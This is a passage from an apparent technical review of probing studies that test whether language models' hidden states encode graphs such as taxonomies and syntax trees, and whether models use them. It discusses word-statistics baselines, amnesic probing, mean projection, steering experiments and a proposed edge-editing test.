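As in Diera and Scherp's study, the statements also name both items together, which makes the relation easier to find than in two separately computed node vectors. Gangloff came closer to that case by asking "Is $x$ a $c$?" and taking the hidden state at the object's name, before the structure appears. The direction from the average non-member to the average member of a structure separated members from non-members among new objects with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.89. Some information about membership is therefore already available at the object's name. The original concept vectors did not capture it because of the texts and tokens averaged to make them.

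On the longer texts, however, even this improved direction got at most two of six close pairs right. There, the original concept vectors wrongly scored texts about $S_3$ higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers. $S_3$ is the standard example of a non-abelian group, so texts about it often discuss the property it lacks, and word association links the two concepts as if $S_3$ had that property.

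All of these tests concern whether an object belongs to a structure. The results suggest that the models could also distinguish which of two structures includes the other, but Gangloff did not train a probe on statements such as "every field is a ring".

### Nonsense words and nearby nouns

In grammar, word meanings can serve as a similar shortcut. Someone who knew what "dog", "chased" and "ball" mean, but no grammar, could still guess that both nouns belong with the verb. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed this clue by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words, wherever they had an invented word with a matching form. This produces sentences like "the prugs flomed a skeel", which have a clear structure but no meaning. They trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on sentences with and without the replacements.

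One of their probes was the parser that shares the structural probe's matrix but is trained only to find the right edges. Its UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. On BERT it still scored 20.4 points higher than fixed word vectors combined with word positions, so word meanings can't account for everything it found.

The structural probe did less well on the nonsense sentences. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the same tree for every sentence of a given length, built from the most common edges. BERT's lead over this baseline in Spearman correlation shrank from 0.078 on ordinary sentences to 0.037 on nonsense ones, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from joining neighbouring words.

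They do not conclude that the models lack syntax. The probes had trained only on real words, so they may have learned to rely on meaning even if the hidden states also encode syntax independently of meaning. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but they had too few invented words for that. The invented words are also unfamiliar to the model, which probably splits many of them into unusual tokens, so poorer hidden states may explain part of the drop.

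The 2025 study by Diego-Simón and colleagues is compatible with this finding, although it seems to point the other way. Structural probes were about as accurate on unpredictable words as on predictable ones, so the researchers expected them to cope better with nonsense than with long or deep structures. But an unexpected real word still has a meaning and a familiar spelling.

The same study shows how the probes' bias toward nearby words leads to wrong trees. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the Polar Probe tended to attach the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". It made more errors when both nouns were singular or both plural, and when the verb had the wrong form. Closeness also affected accuracy more than depth in the tree did. In sentences with nested clauses, the probe found the edge between the innermost subject and verb, which are deepest in the tree but next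 to each other, more accurately than the outer edges.

According to Diego-Simón and colleagues, the probe's accuracy likely falls with distance in part because most edges in its training sentences join adjacent words, so it can learn from its labels to favor adjacent words. They add that the model itself may encode some structures imperfectly. The Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly with distance than the structural probe's, perhaps because learning the types of relations made it rely less on position.

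### What a tie with word statistics should mean

Word-statistics baselines should be as routine as held-out test data. The comparison is fair only if the baseline goes through the same probe, with the same split and a similar number of dimensions, and if its statistics suit the graph:

- For a learned taxonomy, fixed word vectors from a large corpus are a natural choice, since they came close to the language models in Aspillaga and colleagues' study.
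- For a described graph, the baseline should record which names share a sentence, and mix each name's vector with those of its neighbours.
- For grammar, it should combine word meaning with word position, and the test should include nonsense sentences.

The most useful cases to report are the ones that are hardest for the baseline. Symmetric counts don't indicate which of two concepts is more general, and they tend to mix what an object is with what people discuss when they mention it. Results on edge direction and near misses like $S_3$ are therefore more informative than another correlation with path length.

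A tie with word statistics doesn't make it wrong to talk about a model's knowledge, because "word statistics" can cover statistics of any complexity. Counts of ordered phrases such as "animals such as dogs" supply the direction that plain co-occurrence lacks. Language models are trained to estimate another statistic, the probability of the next word given everything before it. A model could therefore know that poodles are dogs and have learned it entirely from patterns in text.

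If simple counts recover a graph as well as the hidden states do, the recovery can't support the claim that the model has learned the relations in it. That claim needs other evidence, such as correct answers in cases where word association favors a wrong answer.

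## Whether the model uses the recovered graph

A graph can be present in a model's hidden states without affecting the model's output. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is a concept's depth in a taxonomy, and the next layer uses only the second. A probe that reads the first number gets every depth right, but changing poodle's depth in the hidden state from 2 to 5 would change the probe's output and not the model's.

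Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call such information inert in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They gave four open models long random walks over grids of unrelated words, as Park and colleagues had done, and the hidden states again came to match the grid. The models reliably continued the walk with a neighbouring word when it was part of their own unfinished response. They did much worse when the same walk came in the user's message, separated from the reply by a few formatting tokens, although their hidden states matched the grid at least as well.

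The models also had trouble applying a rule, such as "go two rows down", that the prompt illustrated with examples. They got about 40% right on a four-by-four grid. Some got more than 75% right when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so learning the rule was not the main obstacle. However, the words' hidden states matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. Some failures may therefore have occurred because the models did not carry the grid over from the walk to the examples, rather than because they did not use it.

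The weakest evidence that a model uses a graph is a correlation between how well a probe recovers the graph and how well the model answers. The evidence is stronger if the model's answers get worse when researchers remove the graph from the hidden states. It is strongest if researchers make a specific change to the graph in the hidden states and the model gives the new answer that the changed graph implies.

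### Probe errors and wrong answers

Diego-Simón and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B about one relation in each of 500 described graphs, for example "Which variable is immediately greater than y?", and recorded the model's raw score for the correct answer. The score tended to be lower where the Polar Probe made larger errors about relation types, but showed no such correlation with errors about which entities share an edge. This fits the earlier suspicion that names may be close together only because they appeared in the same sentence. Closeness alone can't determine the answer to the example question, because the variables just above and just below y are equally close to it.

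The correlation could have a common cause. If the model processed a description badly, both the probe and the answer would be less accurate, even if the model computed its answer from other parts of the hidden state. A common cause could also explain the higher probe scores that Dawes et al. and Zhong et al. found for correct answers.

### Removing the information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced a test based on removal. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, and deleted the direction it relied on. For a classifier with weights $w$, this changes the hidden state to

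$$h' = h - \frac{w^{\top}h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

They then trained a new classifier on what was left, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until no linear classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered hidden states through the rest of BERT-base and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

The test has two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, because any large deletion can hurt performance. The second adds the true labels back and retrains the output layer, to check whether losing the property explains the drop in performance. This second control is lenient, because the added labels and retraining raise accuracy by three to four points even when no information has been removed.

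Phrase boundaries were the clearest case of information that was present but unused. A linear probe detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy and the end with 83%, compared with 59% for guessing the most common label. Removing this information from the last layer left word prediction at 94%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, though six is a small sample. Phrase boundaries may still matter earlier in the network, since removing them from the middle layers made BERT somewhat worse at guessing hidden words.

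The results for other properties depended heavily on how much else the method deleted. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments and compared the original method with mean projection. For each label, mean projection removes one direction, which is the difference between the average hidden state for that label and the average for all others. The table gives word-prediction accuracy, which was 94% before any removal.

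| Property | Original method: directions | Property removed (%) | Random removal (%) | Mean projection: directions | Property removed (%) | Random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 779 | 9 | 5 | 41 | 79 | 94 |
| Detailed part of speech | 765 | 15 | 5 | 45 | 65 | 94 |
| Broad part of speech | 240 | 73 | 90 | 12 | 87 | 94 |

With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the classifiers' directions in two of the three cases. BERT-base's hidden states have only 768 numbers, so removing 765 random directions leaves almost nothing. The classifiers' directions probably overlapped, so removing them left slightly more. The mean projection results are more credible. They suggest that BERT uses these properties but loses 7 to 29 points without them, rather than the 21 to 85 found with the original method. LEACE, which provably removes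 everything a linear classifier could use, gave similar results with somewhat smaller losses.

A removal that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Elazar and colleagues found that later layers can rebuild information removed from an earlier one. When they removed information about broad parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, the scores of probes on the later layers fell by only 6 to 13 points.

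Dawes and colleagues combined the five dimensions of the distance probe with the direction of the depth probe for their 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They deleted these six dimensions from layer 31 while the model solved tree problems that it had previously got right. Accuracy fell about as much as when they deleted the six directions in which hidden states varied most during the model's written reasoning, but less than when they deleted the six main directions for the tree-node tokens. They also deleted a random six-dimensional subspace as another control.

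The random control is too easy to beat. The probes were limited to the ten main directions of variation, which held about 90% of the variance in most layers. A random six-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120 dimensions holds about 0.1% on average. Deleting almost any six dimensions from those ten would therefore do more damage than deleting six random ones, even if those six didn't encode a tree. A fairer control would draw random subspaces from within the ten. The researchers also deleted the subspace at every token, including in the written reasoning, so the damage may not have involved the tree.

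On GSM8K math problems, deleting the distance subspace made the reasoning model lose 5.5% of its correct answers (20 of 364), while deleting a random subspace made it lose 2.7% (10 of 364). The chat model lost 33.8% and 6.2%, respectively. The random control has the same weakness here.

The HiBench results show that testing only problems the model first got right can also mislead. On 82 questions about the common ancestor of two nodes, the model originally got 33 right. After the deletion it still got 17 of those 33 right, compared with 24 after random deletion. But it also got 16 questions right that it had previously got wrong, so the deletion changed many answers without lowering the total. Dawes and colleagues call their causal results outside the tree task exploratory.

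### Changing the graph

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used structural probes to change a grammar tree instead of deleting it. They chose sentences with two valid readings, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". If she saw both of them, the missing word is "were". If the dog starts a new clause, it is "was". They took BERT-large's hidden states $z$ for the sentence and adjusted them step by step until the probe's output matched a chosen tree $T$:

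$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\,\nabla_z\,\mathrm{loss}\big(\mathrm{probe}(z),\,T\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. Unlike in ordinary probe training, the probe stays fixed and the hidden states change. The remaining layers then processed the altered states and predicted the missing word.

With a distance probe, changing the hidden states toward the tree that calls for a plural verb made plural verbs more likely than changing them toward the other tree. With a three-layer version of the probe, the difference was significant in layers 4 to 21 of the model. General damage can't easily explain this, since both changes started from the same hidden states and used the same probe. The change might have altered a signal for "plural" directly, because plural verbs and joined subjects occur together in the probe's training sentences. But the method also worked on sentences like "When the dog scratched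 the vet ___ ran", where one tree calls for a noun or pronoun such as "she" and the other for an adverb such as "immediately".

The depth probes also recovered the trees well, but changing hidden states through them did not consistently shift the predictions. In a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions, none of the probes had a consistent effect, even though the altered states had the intended trees. Tucker and colleagues suggest that this model may not use the syntax that the probes detect. They also found that probes with more layers produced larger effects than the linear one, which is a reason not to always prefer simple probes.

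Later work has mostly used simpler changes, such as adding a fixed vector to a hidden state, which researchers call steering. Diego-Simón and colleagues steered with the Polar Probe's prototypes. A prototype $p_r$ lies in the mapped space, so they first converted it into a vector that they could add to a hidden state:

$$v = B^{\dagger}p_r, \qquad h \leftarrow h \pm \alpha v$$

$B^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of the probe's matrix. If the rows of $B$ are independent, $v$ is the shortest vector that $B$ maps to $p_r$, so the change moves the entity by exactly $\pm\alpha p_r$ in the mapped space. They applied this change to the entity that was the correct answer to a question. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, adding the vector made that answer more likely, and subtracting it made the answer less likely.

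The opposite effects of the two signs rule out simple damage, but the direction could still just make an entity more likely to be the answer. Suppose y, x and z are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and the question asks which variable is immediately greater than y. The answer is x, but moving x to 3 puts it beyond z, so the answer should change to z. If x became more likely instead, the direction would not be acting as a position on the line. Diego-Simón and colleagues report no steering with random directions or with the prototype of a different relation. It would also help to apply the change to a wrong answer, since the model should switch to that answer only if its new position makes it correct.

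Zhong and colleagues steered a whole reasoning graph at once. They stopped Qwen3-4B after 384 tokens of its answer to a ProofWriter problem and found where it had mentioned facts or conclusions from the proof. They then moved the hidden states at those mentions one step, of at most 0.1% of the hidden states' length, in the direction that brought the predictions of the depth, distance and adjacency probes closer to the true graph. The model then continued from the altered states, and in some runs they repeated the procedure after 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. They tested 121 problems that the model had first got wrong and 121 that it had got right, with three random continuations of each.

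| Steering after | Correct, first wrong (of 363) | Correct, first right (of 363) |
|---|---|---|
| no steering | 47 | 332 |
| 384 tokens | 63 | 331 |
| 384 and 1,024 tokens | 71 | 336 |
| 384, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens | 73 | 334 |

The results on the second group, the problems the model usually gets right, make it less likely that steering only made the answers more random. ProofWriter's answers are true or false, so more random answers would raise accuracy on problems the model nearly always gets wrong. They should also lower accuracy on the second group. Accuracy there did not fall, though those answers may have been harder to disturb.

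A more serious problem is that the researchers computed the step from the true graph, which contains the statements the proof uses and their order. A struggling model may not have worked this out, so the altered hidden states could have given it a hint. In that case, the result would show that the model can use information placed in its hidden states, but not that it normally stores its reasoning there or uses what it stores. Steering towards a wrong graph with a step of the same size would be a good comparison, particularly if the wrong graph implied a specific wrong answer. Zhong and colleagues report neither this comparison nor one with a random step.

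| Study | Intervention | Random directions | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and colleagues | removes a word property | yes | true labels restored |
| Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | removes a word property | yes | true labels restored, other removal methods |
| Dawes and colleagues | removes a tree's subspace | yes, but from the whole hidden state | main directions of variation |
| Tucker and colleagues | changes a grammar tree | none reported | the sentence's other valid tree |
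| Diego-Simón and colleagues | adds a relation's direction | none reported | opposite sign |
| Zhong and colleagues | moves towards the true graph | none reported | problems first answered correctly |

### Reading and writing directions

Steering with a probe's direction can fail even when the model uses the concept, because later layers may use a different direction from the one the probe found. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state are both set to 1 when a concept is present, a probe learns to read the first, and later layers use only the second. Changing the first number then has no effect on the output. A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

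Gangloff compared each mathematical concept vector with an estimated writing vector, the direction that most increases the probability of the concept's name. For single-token names, the median cosine between the two vectors was 0.02 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.01 in the 32-billion-parameter one. For emotions, the mean was 0.06 and 0.09, respectively.

These small differences have large effects. Adding a vector moves the hidden state along the writing direction in proportion to the cosine between the two, so at a cosine of 0.02, the concept vector has to be 50 times as strong as the writing vector to have the same effect on the name. In the larger model, adding an emotion's concept vector typically placed the first token of its name between 20th and 40th among all tokens by increase in probability. For mathematical concepts with technical names, the typical rank was between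 16,000 and 29,000, which is within the range for random directions. Strengthening the vectors enough to compensate made the text incoherent.

The formula for $B^{\dagger}p_r$ has the same limitation, because it depends only on the probe and not on what later layers do with the hidden state. Before steering, a researcher could compute the cosine between this vector and a relation's writing direction. A low value would help explain a weak steering effect.

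### Editing a single edge

A more decisive test would change one edge and check whether exactly the answers that depend on it change. Suppose a prompt describes a family in which Ann and Eve are sisters, Bob is Ann's only child, Cleo is Bob's child and Finn is Eve's child. The edit makes Eve Bob's mother instead of Ann:

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Bob's mother? | Ann | Eve |
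| Who is Cleo's grandmother? | Ann | Eve |
| Who are Eve's children? | Finn | Bob and Finn |
| Who is Cleo's parent? | Bob | Bob |
| Who is Eve's sister? | Ann | Ann |

In the geometry of a distance probe, editing one edge means moving more than one node. If only Bob moved, his distance and direction from Cleo would change too, which would break a second edge. Both have to move by the same amount:

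$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + B^{\dagger}B\,(h_{\text{Eve}}-h_{\text{Ann}}) \qquad \text{for } i = \text{Bob, Cleo}$$

In the mapped space, Bob then has the same position relative to Eve that he had relative to Ann, and Cleo's position relative to Bob stays the same.

A random change of the same size should not produce the pattern in the table, and moving Bob towards a third woman should make her the new answer. The model should also answer the same questions correctly when the prompt itself describes the edited family, because we can't expect an edit to produce correct answers if the model gets them wrong from the text. If the answer about Bob's mother changed but the one about Cleo's grandmother didn't, the model would probably be looking up individual facts rather than following a path through the graph.

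None of the interventions described here tests this. Tucker and colleagues came closest when they changed the grammar tree, since the new tree predicts a particular word, but the two trees differ in several edges and each sentence provides only one answer to check. Kim and colleagues did check related facts after changing the husband a model associated with a woman, but they edited the model's weights rather than a graph recovered by a probe.

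A negative result would be hard to interpret because the prompt still contains the statement that Ann is Bob's mother. While processing the question, the model can use attention to retrieve the relation from this statement, bypassing the edited hidden states. To prevent this, the researcher would have to block attention from the question to the description, or edit every mention of the names. Even then, the edit could fail because later layers use different directions from those the probe found.

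The test is harder to interpret for a learned taxonomy. If an edit moved "poodle" from dog to cat, a model that relied on the taxonomy should start to describe poodles as animals that meow. But the model may also have learned directly that poodles bark, and then its answer would stay the same even if it used the taxonomy for less familiar animals. Rare or invented species would make a cleaner test because the model has learned little about them beyond their category.
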